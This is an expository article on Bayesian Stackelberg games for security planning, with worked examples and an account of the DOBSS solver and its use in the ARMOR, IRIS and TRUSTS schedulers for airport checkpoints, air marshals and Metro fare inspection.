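# Bayesian Stackelberg Games: Planning Security Against a Distribution of Attacker Types

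## Planning against attackers whose identity is unknown

A Bayesian Stackelberg game is a mathematical model in which one player commits to a plan without knowing exactly who the opponent is, and the opponent can study the plan before acting. Stackelberg games are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who studied markets in which one firm sets its output before a rival does. "Bayesian" means that the first player assigns probabilities to the possible opponents. As Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, the model applies to pricing, contracts and road tolls. It also applies to security, because a police force or border patrol has too few people to guard everything, and anyone patient can watch where they go.

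In the security version, the defender moves first and the attacker responds (most papers call them the leader and the follower). The defender lists the types of attacker who might appear, assigns each a probability, and looks for the plan with the best average result. Most of this is ordinary optimisation, but the probabilities are contentious because someone has to supply them before any attacker has appeared.

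### Why a defender would commit to a plan

Suppose a town has one patrol car and two banks. If the car always sits outside the same bank, a robber who watches for a week will rob the other one. So the defender picks a probability for each bank and lets chance decide where the car goes each night. This is called a mixed strategy. The attacker can learn the probabilities by watching long enough, but he can't learn in advance which bank the car will guard tonight. He then chooses the action that gives him the most on average against those probabilities, which is called his best response.

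Being watched can help the defender, as a small table in *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) shows. The table is adapted from earlier work, and each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the defender plays a, since it gives her a higher payoff than b whatever the attacker does. The attacker can predict this, so he plays c, and the defender gets 2. Neither player can gain by changing only their own action, so (a, c) is a Nash equilibrium.

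Now suppose the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker sees it before choosing. If she commits to b, the attacker expects 0 from c and 2 from d, so he plays d and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, he expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so he still plays d, and she gets the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5. Her payoff rises from 2 to 3.5, with no change to the payoff table, because committing to play b half the time makes d the attacker's better choice.

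The defender can do even better than the coin toss. If she plays a with probability q, the attacker expects q from c and 2(1−q) from d, so d is his best response as long as q is at most 2/3. Over that range she gets 4q + 3(1−q), or 3 + q, so she wants q as large as possible. At q = 2/3 she gets 11/3, about 3.67, if the attacker chooses d. But he is indifferent between c and d at that point, and if he chooses c, her payoff falls to 5/3.

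Game theorists deal with this by assuming that an indifferent attacker picks the action that suits the defender. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) still describes the rule as customary. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) justifies it in a footnote by noting that the defender can usually adjust her plan slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the action she wants. With q = 0.66 instead of 2/3, she gets 3.66 without relying on this assumption. Without the convention, the game would have no best plan, because the defender could always do better by moving q closer to 2/3.

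The advantage of going first is general. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the equilibrium payoffs of a player who commits are, taken as a set, at least as high as that player's Nash payoffs. This is mainly because the defender can always commit to the strategy she would have played in the simultaneous game, so given the rule about ties, the option to commit can't leave her with less.

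All of this assumes that the attacker sees the plan, an assumption Korzhyk and colleagues question. Surveillance takes money and time, undercover officers are hard to count, and some attackers won't bother to watch. A defender may therefore not know whether the attacker will see the plan first or choose a target without seeing it, as in a simultaneous game. In a large class of security games, the same plan works in both cases. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of it, as when each guard covers one target, then every optimal plan to commit to is also an equilibrium plan in the simultaneous game. The result fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, and Korzhyk and colleagues don't consider games with more than one kind of attacker.

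### Attacker types

The defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to compute her plan, but he doesn't need to know hers because he only has to observe what she does. This is a problem for the defender because she rarely knows what a stranger wants or is capable of.

The standard way to handle such ignorance comes from the economist John Harsanyi. When two players don't know each other's payoffs, each must form a belief about the other's payoffs, then a belief about the other's belief about their own, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this endless chain by combining everything private about a player (aims, resources, information) into one description, the player's type. He then imagined a lottery before play starts that draws each player's type from a distribution they all know. Each player sees only their own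 type. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about the result of a lottery, which game theorists already knew how to handle. Types can also differ in what they are able to do. If an attacker has no explosives, Harsanyi's method keeps "use explosives" on his list of actions but gives it a payoff so bad that he would never choose it.

Harsanyi's general theory requires that one shared distribution could have produced all the players' beliefs. The follow-up, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III*, examines when such a distribution exists and shows that it is essentially unique when it does. A security game needs only the defender's beliefs about the attacker, because there is one defender with one type, and the attacker can see her plan without forming any belief about her. The defender's beliefs are the prior, which gives each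 attacker type a probability that is fixed before anyone attacks.

### The defender's problem

Write x for the defender's plan, θ for an attacker type and p(θ) for the prior probability of that type. Let j(θ, x) be the best response of type θ to the plan x, and let U(θ, x, j) be the defender's expected payoff when she uses plan x and type θ takes action j. The defender then solves:

> Choose x to maximise the sum, over all types θ, of p(θ) × U(θ, x, j(θ, x)).

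To evaluate a plan, the defender works out how each type of attacker would respond and how much she would lose, then averages the losses, weighting each by the prior probability of that type. Comparing plans is difficult because the responses change with the plan. If she guards one terminal more heavily, one type may switch to another terminal while a second type keeps the same target.

A computer can easily find the defender's best plan when there is only one attacker type. For each action the attacker might take, it finds the best plan among those that make that action his best response, then keeps the best of these plans. With several types, the defender has to consider combinations of responses, one from each type, and five types with ten targets each allow 100,000 combinations. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance, and most computer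 scientists expect that none exists. Paruchuri and colleagues found an exact method that avoids listing the combinations, and it became the core of a scheduling system for Los Angeles International Airport.

A defender who distrusts the probabilities can use the worst-case plan, also called the minimax plan, which minimizes the largest expected loss that any listed type can cause. It uses the same list of types and the same payoffs as the Bayesian plan, but not p(θ). Gan et al., in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, describe a similar division in the research literature. Researchers compute the Bayesian plan when the defender has a distribution over types, and look for plans that perform well across intervals of possible payoffs when she knows only the intervals that contain the attacker's payoffs.

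When the attacker's aims aren't the exact opposite of the defender's, planning for the worst case can mean either minimising what the attacker can gain or making the defender's own worst outcome as good as possible. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets, where the attacker values the targets equally but the defender's stakes differ from target to target. The defender covers each target with probability 1/3 under the first goal, and with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 under the second. The two goals coincide when everything the attacker gains is the defender's loss.

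Whether a defender benefits from learning the attacker's type also depends on whether she maximises her average or worst-case payoff. Albert and colleagues studied repeated games against one attacker whose type stays fixed and who knows that the defender is trying to learn it. They proved that, under conditions on how the payoffs arise, a defender who maximises her average payoff under a prior can benefit from learning in nearly all randomly generated games with many types. They argue that learning generally doesn't help a defender with a worst-case objective.

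### Two targets and two attackers

A small example shows exactly how the two plans differ. One patrol protects two targets. It covers target A with probability x and target B with probability 1−x, and an attack on a covered target does no damage. The attacker is one of two types, and the loss from a successful attack depends on the type.

| Attacker type | Loss at A, if uncovered | Loss at B, if uncovered |
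|---|---|---|
| Organised group | 9 | 3 |
| Opportunist | 1 | 3 |

Each type attacks where its expected damage is greatest, so the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Ties don't matter, since an indifferent attacker does the same damage at either target. Commitment brings no advantage, because in a two-player zero-sum game the defender does equally well whether it commits first or moves at the same time as the attacker. The effects below therefore all come from uncertainty about who is attacking.

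If the attacker is the group, an attack on target A does 9(1−x) damage on average, because A is uncovered with probability 1−x, and an attack on target B does 3x, because B is uncovered with probability x. The group prefers A when 9(1−x) > 3x, or x < 3/4. Its expected damage therefore falls as x rises to 3/4 and climbs afterwards, so the best plan against the group alone is x = 3/4, with an expected loss of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25.

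The opportunist's figures are 1−x at A and 3x at B, so he prefers A only when x is below 1/4. The best plan against him alone is x = 1/4, with a loss of 0.75. Planning against the group therefore shifts the patrol towards A, while planning against the opportunist shifts it towards B.

Let p be the probability that the attacker is the group. The expected loss then has a different formula on each of three stretches of x:

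- With x at most 1/4, both types attack A. The expected loss is 9p(1−x) + (1−p)(1−x), or (1+8p)(1−x). This falls as x rises, so the best point on the stretch is x = 1/4.
- With x between 1/4 and 3/4, the group attacks A and the opportunist attacks B. The expected loss is 9p(1−x) + 3(1−p)x, or 9p + (3−12p)x.
- With x at least 3/4, both types attack B. The expected loss is 3x, whatever p is, and the best point on the stretch is x = 3/4.

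The best plan must therefore have x from 1/4 to 3/4, where the loss is linear in x with slope 3−12p. When p is below 1/4, the slope is positive, so the defender's best choice is x = 1/4. When p is above 1/4, the slope is negative, so her best choice is x = 3/4. When p is exactly 1/4, every plan in this range gives the same loss, 2.25.

| Plan | Loss if the group attacks | Loss if the opportunist attacks | Expected loss |
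|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1/4 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 6p |
| x = 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The worst-case plan is easier to find. An attack on B causes a loss of 3 whoever carries it out, and an attack on A causes a larger loss if the group carries it out, so the group is at least as damaging as the opportunist under every plan. The defender therefore prepares for the group and plays x = 3/4. Both types then attack B, and each causes an expected loss of 2.25.

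So the two approaches recommend the same patrol when p is above 1/4 and different patrols when it is below. At p = 0.1, the Bayesian plan has an expected loss of 1.35, which is 40 per cent lower than the worst-case plan's 2.25. But if the group does come, the defender loses 6.75 under the Bayesian plan, three times the most it could lose under the worst-case plan. Whether the lower expected loss justifies this risk depends on how accurate the estimate of 0.1 is.

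The worst-case plan doesn't require probabilities, but it still depends on which attacker types the defender includes, and a single extreme type can determine the whole plan. For example, adding a third type that causes a loss of 9 at either target moves the worst-case plan to x = 1/2, with a loss of 4.5.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A statement such as "p = 0.1" can mean either that one in ten of some population of attackers belongs to an organised group, or that the defender is 10 per cent confident that the next attacker does and would bet accordingly. Harsanyi drew this distinction in a footnote, defining subjective probabilities through a player's own choices and objective ones through long-run frequencies, which an independent observer such as an umpire could establish. He added that it is often convenient to treat subjective probabilities as someone's personal estimates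 of frequencies they don't know.

Harsanyi also described chance as drawing the players from hypothetical populations of mixed types, which makes any prior sound like a frequency. Some defenders face a real population, with thousands of offenders and records of what they did, while others have seen only a handful of attacks or none. Albert and colleagues allow for both cases, writing that a prior may come from the defender's beliefs or from observing a population.

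Harsanyi held that the difference between a subjective probability and a known frequency is "immaterial" for choosing a plan. A player who follows the Bayesian rule uses a subjective 0.1 exactly as he would use a known frequency of 0.1. Harsanyi was right, since the formula returns the same x in both cases. But the difference matters a great deal for what the expected loss of 1.35 means and whether it is true.

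If p is a frequency, the figure is a prediction about a series of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks on a patrol with x = 1/4, about 100 should come from the group and cost 6.75 each on average, and about 900 should come from opportunists and cost 0.75 each. The total is 1,350, or 1.35 per attack, and a clerk with access to the records could check it. The records could also expose a bad prior. If the group really accounted for 30 per cent of attacks, a run of 20 attacks without it would happen less than once in a thousand times. If it accounted for 10 per cent, such a run would happen about 12 per cent of the time. Five attacks without the group would tell the defender much less: the chance is 17 per cent in the one case and 59 per cent in the other. (Even good records describe the attackers who came under the old patrol plan, and a new plan may attract different ones.)

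If p is a degree of belief about an attack that has never happened, there is no series of attacks to check it against. The next attacker will either be the group or not, and either result is compatible with p = 0.1. The defender may still have excellent reasons for her number, such as intelligence reports or the judgement of career specialists, and others can examine those reasons.

In the example, the defender needs a much less precise prior to choose a plan than to state the expected loss. To choose between the two patrols, the defender only has to know whether the probability is above or below 1/4. Two analysts who put the probability of the group at 2 per cent and 20 per cent will both send the patrol to A a quarter of the time, but the first will report an expected loss of 0.87 and the second 1.95. Without a record of attacks to count, nobody can tell which figure is right.

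## Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of software for choosing where to stop cars. Researchers at the University of Southern California had built the software, called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). It treats each time slot as a separate Bayesian Stackelberg game between the police and an attacker of unknown type. In November, the police started using a second version to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals.

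The police had asked for a way to randomise. The airport served 60 to 70 million passengers a year, the authorities had already arrested several people for plotting to attack it, and there weren't enough officers to watch every road and terminal. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the police had been alternating their checkpoints, so a road with a checkpoint one day had none the next. Anyone who noticed this pattern could drive past once and know which road to use the next day. Choosing roads with equal probability would remove the pattern, but the road to a half-empty terminal would get as much protection as the road to the busiest one.

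### What the police had to supply

In the checkpoint game, the police choose which inbound roads to put checkpoints on. With two checkpoints and five roads, there are ten possible pairs. The attacker chooses a road to come in by or stays away. The payoffs are harder to specify than the moves, because the model needs one number for the police and one for the attacker for every combination of police move, attacker move and attacker type.

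In ARMOR, the payoffs depend on the chance that a checkpoint on a given road would catch the attacker (which falls as traffic gets heavier), the damage he would do if he got through there, and his capabilities. The two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, since an attacker who gets caught may still benefit from the publicity.

Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) report in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that security experts supplied formulas for calculating payoffs from passenger loads, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity value of a target. The formulas are confidential. Jain and colleagues write that the attackers would ideally have supplied their own payoffs. Since that was impossible, the experts estimated them from intelligence.

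The project relied on experts for the attacker types and their probabilities too. The types differ in what they can do, how they plan and how much money they have. Pita and colleagues mention smugglers, criminals and terrorists as examples. They illustrate a prior with two hypothetical types, a well-financed attacker who could do great damage (20 per cent) and an amateur who couldn't (80 per cent). The published accounts of ARMOR don't give the probabilities the police used.

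Even the number of types is unclear. Pita and colleagues write that the police considered four types necessary, but elsewhere in the same paper they treat the number as secret. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, a later account by Pita, Jain and colleagues, gives four as the minimum, while *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security*, by Jain, Pita and colleagues, gives "up to" four. A police force has good reasons to hide its list of expected attackers, but secrecy prevents outsiders from examining the prior. The police themselves had little to check it against, because attacks on any one airport are rare.

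The police could update the inputs as intelligence came in, by raising the payoff of a threatened target, adding an attacker type or adjusting the probabilities. They could also override the schedule by forcing or forbidding a checkpoint at a particular time, although this could undo the randomisation. Suppose the plan puts two checkpoints on roads A and B with probability 70 per cent, on A and C with 15 per cent, and on B and C with 15 per cent. If an officer forbids road C, A and B are the only choice left. ARMOR displayed a warning when an override conflicted badly with the plan, but left the decision to the officer. Jain and colleagues report that officers chose not to modify the schedules, and take this as a sign that the officers thought the schedules were good. It could also mean that the officers rarely had specific intelligence to add.

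### Why several attacker types make the problem hard

With one attacker type, the computer runs one search for each action the attacker might take. Each search is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the plan's probabilities, subject to limits on weighted sums of those same probabilities. Computers solve linear programs quickly. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this approach in 2006, and the ARMOR papers call it the multiple-LPs method.

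To handle several attacker types, the method first has to turn the Bayesian game into an ordinary game against one attacker. The standard way to do this is the Harsanyi transformation, which *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* illustrates with a small example. Suppose type 1 chooses between c and d, and type 2 chooses between c′ and d′. The single attacker in the transformed game has four actions, cc′, cd′, dc′ and dd′, each of which specifies a choice for each type. If type 1 has probability α, the police's payoff from playing action a against cc′ is α times their payoff when type 1 plays c, plus (1−α) times their payoff when type 2 plays c′.

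The transformation turns n attacker types with k actions each into one attacker with kⁿ actions. The largest game at the airport, for the dog patrols, had 784 actions for the police and 8 for each attacker type. With four types, the original game fits in four tables with about 25,000 cells in total. The transformed game needs one table with 8⁴ = 4,096 columns and more than 3.2 million cells, and the multiple-LPs method must solve a linear program for every column.

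Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the problem is NP-hard when there are several types. It is hard because the police have to use the same plan against every type. If they could use a different plan for each, they could solve four small problems separately. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that fast methods exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

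### How DOBSS finds a plan

ARMOR's solver, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), keeps the attacker types in separate tables. Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this gives the same answer as the Harsanyi transformation. Once the police have fixed their plan, no type's payoff depends on what another type would have done. If one type could do better by switching roads, the combined attacker could do better by changing only that type's part of the instruction. The combined attacker's instruction is therefore a best response exactly when each type's part of it is a best response for that type.

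Let x(i) be the probability that the police take action i, and let p(θ) be the prior probability of type θ. When the police take action i and type θ takes action j, the police get D(θ, i, j) and the attacker gets A(θ, i, j). The variable q(θ, j) is 1 if type θ responds with action j and 0 if he doesn't, a(θ) is the highest expected payoff available to type θ, and M is a very large number. DOBSS then starts from this problem:

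> Maximise the sum, over all θ, i and j, of p(θ) × D(θ, i, j) × x(i) × q(θ, j), subject to:
>
> 1. The x(i) add up to 1.
> 2. For each type θ, the q(θ, j) add up to 1.
> 3. For each type θ and action j, 0 ≤ a(θ) − [sum over i of A(θ, i, j) × x(i)] ≤ (1 − q(θ, j)) × M.
> 4. Each x(i) lies between 0 and 1.
> 5. Each q(θ, j) is either 0 or 1.
> 6. Each a(θ) can be any number.

The objective is to maximise the police's average payoff, weighted by the prior. Constraints 1 and 4 make the plan a proper set of probabilities. Constraints 2 and 5 make each attacker type choose exactly one action. The attacker never needs to randomise, because if a mixture of roads is optimal for him, each road in it is just as good on its own. Constraint 6 allows an attacker's best payoff to be negative.

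Constraint 3 ensures that each type's chosen action is a best response. The left inequality makes a(θ) at least as large as the expected payoff from every action. For the chosen action, the right-hand side is zero, so a(θ) can't exceed that action's payoff, which must therefore be at least as high as any other action's. For every other action, the right-hand side is M, which is so large that the right inequality has no effect.

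For example, suppose that under some plan three roads are worth 5, 3 and 2 to an attacker. The left inequality requires a(θ) to be at least 5. If the solver selected the road worth 3, the right inequality would require a(θ) to be at most 3, which contradicts the left one. So the solver has to select the road worth 5. If two roads were worth 5, the solver could select either, and would choose the one better for the police because it is maximising their payoff. The program therefore includes the usual convention about ties.

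One obstacle remains, because the objective multiplies x(i) by q(θ, j), and both are unknown. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, z(θ, i, j). For each type, these variables form a table with a row for every police action and a column for every attacker action. They then rewrite the constraints for these tables:

- The entries in each type's table lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
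- The column for the type's chosen action must add up to 1, so every other column is zero.
- Each row total gives the probability of one police action. It can't exceed 1, and it replaces x(i) in constraint 3.
- The row totals must be the same in every type's table.

Constraints 2, 5 and 6 are unchanged. The row totals must match, so the police have to use the same plan against every attacker type. Without this requirement, the program would split into a separate, easy problem for each type.

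The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software solves such programs by branch and bound, which divides the possible combinations into groups and discards any group it can prove doesn't contain the best answer. The airport's dog-patrol game with four types has 32 yes-or-no variables, which allow 4,096 combinations of responses. In the worst case DOBSS would go through all of them, but in practice it can usually skip many, whereas the multiple-LPs method always solves a separate linear program for each combination.

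Pita and colleagues timed DOBSS and the multiple-LPs method on seven games taken from a week of dog patrols, stopping any run that took longer than 20 minutes. The multiple-LPs method finished with one or two attacker types but not with three. DOBSS solved the games with all four types within 80 seconds. In an artificial game with three houses to guard, Paruchuri and colleagues found that DOBSS could handle 14 types of robber in under 10 seconds, while the older method could handle no more than seven in 30 minutes. The police could therefore have a plan for four attacker types within minutes, though these timings don't show whether the payoffs and probabilities behind it were accurate.

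### How much better the plans scored

Pita and colleagues compared DOBSS with uniform randomisation, which gives every combination of roads the same probability. They used two attacker types to avoid revealing the real list. With one checkpoint, and probabilities of 0.1 for type 1 and 0.9 for type 2, the police's expected payoff was −1.72 under the DOBSS plan and −2.112 under the uniform plan. DOBSS also did better for every other pair of probabilities they tried with one checkpoint.

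DOBSS's plan was bound to score at least as high as the uniform plan, because DOBSS searches all possible mixed strategies for the one with the highest score, and the uniform plan is one of those strategies. The researchers scored both plans with the same payoffs and prior that DOBSS had used in its search, so its plan would have matched or beaten the uniform plan even if every payoff had been wrong. The test does measure how much worse the uniform plan is if the model is right, about 0.39 here, but the payoffs have no units that would translate this into injuries or dollars.

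On one Friday, six dog teams spread evenly across the terminals scored −1.47, while three teams scheduled by DOBSS scored 1.37 and six scored 4.50. If the model is right, scheduling the teams well helped more than doubling their number. The uniform plan does badly because an attacker who knows that every terminal has equal protection will target the one he values most. Equal protection would be the best plan if the terminals were all alike, so the size of DOBSS's advantage depends on how much they differ, and those differences came from the experts' formulas.

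Jain and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison, against schedules like those the police had used before. Their simulated attacker watched for up to 100 days as a single checkpoint moved among five roads, and looked for patterns. Averaged over 100 trials, the game-theoretic plan did better than a fixed rotation and better than a random schedule that never used the same road two days running. This is decent evidence against predictable schedules, but it doesn't test the airport's payoffs or prior, because the researchers drew the target values at random for each trial.

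### Did the prior matter?

In the test most relevant to the prior, Pita and colleagues varied the probabilities of two attacker types and recorded how the plan for two checkpoints changed. When type 1 was certain, the plan used checkpoints 1 and 4 together with probability 0.353. When type 1 had probability 0.4 and type 2 had 0.6, it used checkpoints 3 and 4 together with probability 0.127. They found "very little to no variation" in the plan when type 1's probability was between 0.1 and 0.9, and concluded that their results weren't particularly sensitive to the prior except at the extremes.

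If that conclusion holds generally, it is good news for the police, because two experts could disagree about whether the chance of the attacker being well financed is 15 or 85 per cent and still agree on where to put the checkpoints.

Mathematically, we have reason to expect the plan to stay the same over long ranges of the prior. The plans that produce a given combination of responses form a region with flat sides, and the prior doesn't affect the region's shape. The expected payoff is linear within the region, so the solver can find a best plan at one of its corners. Because there are finitely many corners, the best plan can stay at one corner as the prior changes, then jump when another corner gives a higher payoff. In the example with two targets, it jumped when the group's probability passed 1/4. The airport test suggests that, for the payoffs used, the plan made no large jump between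 0.1 and 0.9.

But the result may have a simpler explanation, which would make it less reassuring. In the comparison with uniform randomisation, type 2 never attacked when there were two checkpoints, and the sensitivity test also used two checkpoints. If the test used the same two types, as seems likely, the police got the same payoff from type 2 under either plan, and only type 1 affected where the checkpoints should go. Changing the probabilities of the two types would then make no difference to the best plan. The real list had about four types, and if several of them were willing to attack different roads, their relative probabilities could matter a lot more.

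The test does cover one kind of error in the payoffs, where an expert overestimates a type's damage by the same factor on every road. The formula multiplies the police's payoffs against each type by that type's probability, so doubling all those payoffs has the same effect on the plan as doubling the odds of that type. But the test didn't vary the relative value of the roads, the attackers' own preferences or the list of types. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* states that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of police units, assuming that the rewards are accurate.

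### Evidence from the roads

Pita and colleagues also looked at how often the police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift in two different weeks.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 33% | 5% | 33% | 0% | 29% |
| Week 2 | 19% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 19% |

They point out that the police didn't use the checkpoints equally and that the pattern changed from week to week, but the samples are small. The percentages fit 21 placements a week. The second week's counts would then be 4, 5, 5, 3 and 4, which is about what equal probabilities would produce. The table does show that the schedule no longer followed a simple alternation, which the police had wanted to fix.

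By January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. That month's police report lists seven discoveries, all of firearms, including 22 guns in one entry for 9 January. Three of the seven led to no arrest. Jain and colleagues also compared 2008 with the 15 months before ARMOR. Officers detected 30 drug-related offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the previous 15 months, and total violations also rose substantially.

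It's hard to know how much of this to credit to ARMOR. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions, because the number of checkpoints and much else changed over the period, and Pita and colleagues note that the deployment wasn't a controlled experiment. More checkpoints would find more guns and drugs even if the police had placed them badly. The drivers they caught are also a poor match for the attackers in the model, who study the police's plan and choose the best road in response. A driver caught with a pistol may never have thought about the schedule. The arrests are therefore little evidence of how likely a well-financed attacker is, and they can't confirm or refute the prior.

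Jain and colleagues say they didn't run a proper trial because they would have had to alternate between the old and new schedules for six months to a year while passenger numbers, the economy and the number of attackers stayed the same. Attackers also respond to what they have seen, so they would behave differently under alternating schedules than under a permanent one. The researchers relied instead on simulations, the arrest figures and the judgement of the police, who were enthusiastic. A senior officer told a congressional committee that the airport had become safer in the previous eighteen months and named ARMOR as one of the reasons.

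### Air marshals

The same research group then built IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), a scheduler for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover armed officers on commercial flights. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe the system in *IRIS*. The service began using it in a pilot programme in October 2009, after an internal evaluation whose details it didn't disclose. The air marshals have tens of thousands of flights a day to protect, compared with a handful of terminals at an airport, and DOBSS couldn't handle a game of that size.

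IRIS uses a different solver, ERASER-C, which avoids listing every combination of marshal assignments. If three guards protect ten sites, DOBSS has to enumerate 120 combinations, while ERASER-C needs only ten numbers, the probability of covering each site. This works only if the outcome of an attack depends only on whether the attacked target has a guard. The model can't represent the benefit of a second marshal or of help from a guard at a neighbouring site. This seems a reasonable limitation for flights, since a marshal on one plane can't help on another.

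Marshals also have to get home, so ERASER-C assigns them to tours of several flights and calculates how often each flight is covered. Tsai and colleagues explain why a shortcut in which the attacker also chooses among tours fails. Suppose one tour contains two flights of medium value, and another contains a very valuable flight and a nearly worthless one. If the two tours had the same total value, the shortcut would protect them equally. But a real attacker can choose a single flight, and he would choose the very valuable one.

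The experts also no longer had to value every target separately. In a test on 2,571 flights over a week, entering the payoffs one by one would have taken 10,284 numbers. IRIS needed only 114 values describing attributes of flights, which it combined with a confidential formula, and users could still correct the figure for an individual flight. With these changes, the system could produce a week's schedule in under 15 minutes. On real flight data with randomly generated payoffs instead of the experts' own, the uniform plan scored up to 19 per cent worse than the IRIS plan, and a plan that weighted flights by their value to the attacker scored up to 9 per cent worse. As at the airport, the researchers scored the plans with the same payoffs that the solver had optimised.

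IRIS probably had only one attacker type. The total of 10,284 payoffs is exactly four per flight, which is enough to give the defender and one attacker type a payoff each with and without a marshal on board. Jain and colleagues also call the airport problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game, but the air marshals' problem simply a Stackelberg game. The count alone isn't conclusive, because Tsai and colleagues also give four payoffs per target for ARMOR, which had several types. But neither paper mentions a list of types or a prior for the air marshals.

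A model with a single attacker type has no type probabilities to dispute. Uncertainty about who might attack goes into the payoffs instead, which have to describe some sort of average attacker, and this can mislead the defender. In the two-target example, if the group and the opportunist are equally likely and the defender merges them into one attacker with average payoffs, she covers A with probability 5/8 and expects to lose 1.875. Her real expected loss is 2.625, because the two attackers choose different targets, which the average attacker can't represent.

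### If the attacker can't see the plan

ARMOR and IRIS both assume that the attacker knows the probabilities behind the schedule. At the airport, the best plan may be the same even if the attacker doesn't know them. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that this holds when each security unit covers one place, as each checkpoint or dog team does. They name ARMOR as a key example of a class of games in which this plan is also unique, though their proof doesn't strictly cover a game with four attacker types.

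Observation could still affect whether an attacker attacks. In the tests with two checkpoints, type 2 stayed away because he knew his chances were poor. An amateur who hasn't watched the roads may not realise this and may attack anyway.

The assumption is less plausible for the air marshals because they travel undercover, so an attacker can't learn the plan by watching, as he could at a roadside checkpoint. The result doesn't apply to them either, since a marshal who flies out has to fly back and can't cover only the outbound flight. The best plan against an attacker who has seen the probabilities can therefore differ from the equilibrium plan against one who hasn't. In experiments by Korzhyk and colleagues, the two plans differed in only a tiny fraction of games in which the attacker chose a single target, but much more often when he could attack several at once, as the hijackers did on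 11 September 2001.

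## Fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro

The researchers who built the airport scheduler also worked on fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro, where there were far more potential attackers, mostly commuters. About 300,000 people a day rode the trains, and most stations had no turnstiles. Riders had to buy a ticket before boarding, but they only had to show it if they met an inspector from the county sheriff's department.

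In *TRUSTS* (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), Yin, Jiang and colleagues treat fare inspection as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The department commits to a randomised patrol plan. Each rider knows how likely he is to meet an inspector on his usual trip and decides whether to buy a ticket.

### A type for every trip

A rider's type is his trip, defined by where and when he boards and gets off. The prior probability of a type is the share of riders who make that trip. The department faces thousands of riders at once, and its revenue is the sum of what it collects from each. Dividing that sum by the number of riders gives the average revenue over types, weighted by their shares. The best plan against the whole crowd is therefore also the best plan against one rider drawn at random.

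Yin and colleagues represent where patrols can go as a graph with one point for each station at each time a train arrives or leaves. Each link is something an inspector can do, such as riding to the next station or staying to check passengers as they leave. A patrol is a path through this graph. A rider's trip is also a path, which ends with a short link for walking out of the station. An inspector can catch a rider only on a link that both paths use.

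Each link has an effectiveness, the share of passengers there whom one inspector can check. The researchers assumed ten checks a minute. They limited the share to half the passengers on a moving train because trains have at least two cars and an inspector can't change cars between stations. An inspector who stays on a train moves on to passengers he hasn't checked yet, so the rider's chances of inspection on successive links add up.

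### One rider's decision

The paper uses the actual fare of $1.50 and a fine of $100. A rider who cares only about his average cost should buy a ticket if his chance of inspection is above 1.5 per cent, since 1.5 per cent of $100 is $1.50.

Suppose the rider's trip covers two stretches of track. An inspector rides the first stretch on 4 per cent of days and the second on 2 per cent, and checks a fifth of the passengers each time. The rider's chance of inspection is 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent. His expected fine is $1.20, which is less than the fare, so he travels without a ticket. If the department also posts an inspector at his exit on 1 per cent of days, and she checks half the people leaving, his chance of inspection rises to 1.7 per cent. His expected fine is then $1.70, which is more than the fare, so he buys a ticket.

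The legal fine was $200, but the researchers halved it because inspectors let some evaders off with a warning. This was a reasonable guess. In a May 2009 operation described in the Metro Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Rail Fare Inspection Program* (2010), deputies found 674 people without a valid fare and cited 334 of them, which at $200 each comes to $99 per evader. In a later trial, only about a third of the people caught got citations, which would put the average fine at about $65 and the break-even chance of inspection at 2.3 per cent.

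### Why a linear program is enough

Write p(λ) for the share of riders with trip λ, and u(λ) for the average amount each of them pays, in fares or fines. Let x(e) be the expected number of inspectors on link e, and f(e) the share of passengers each one checks. The basic version of the problem is:

> Maximise the sum, over all trips λ, of p(λ) × u(λ), subject to:
>
> 1. u(λ) ≤ 1.50.
> 2. u(λ) ≤ 100 × [sum, over the links e in trip λ, of x(e) × f(e)].
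> 3. At every station and time, as many patrols leave as arrive, not counting those starting or finishing.
> 4. The number of patrols is at most the number of units, and their total length is at most the number of units times the longest permitted shift.
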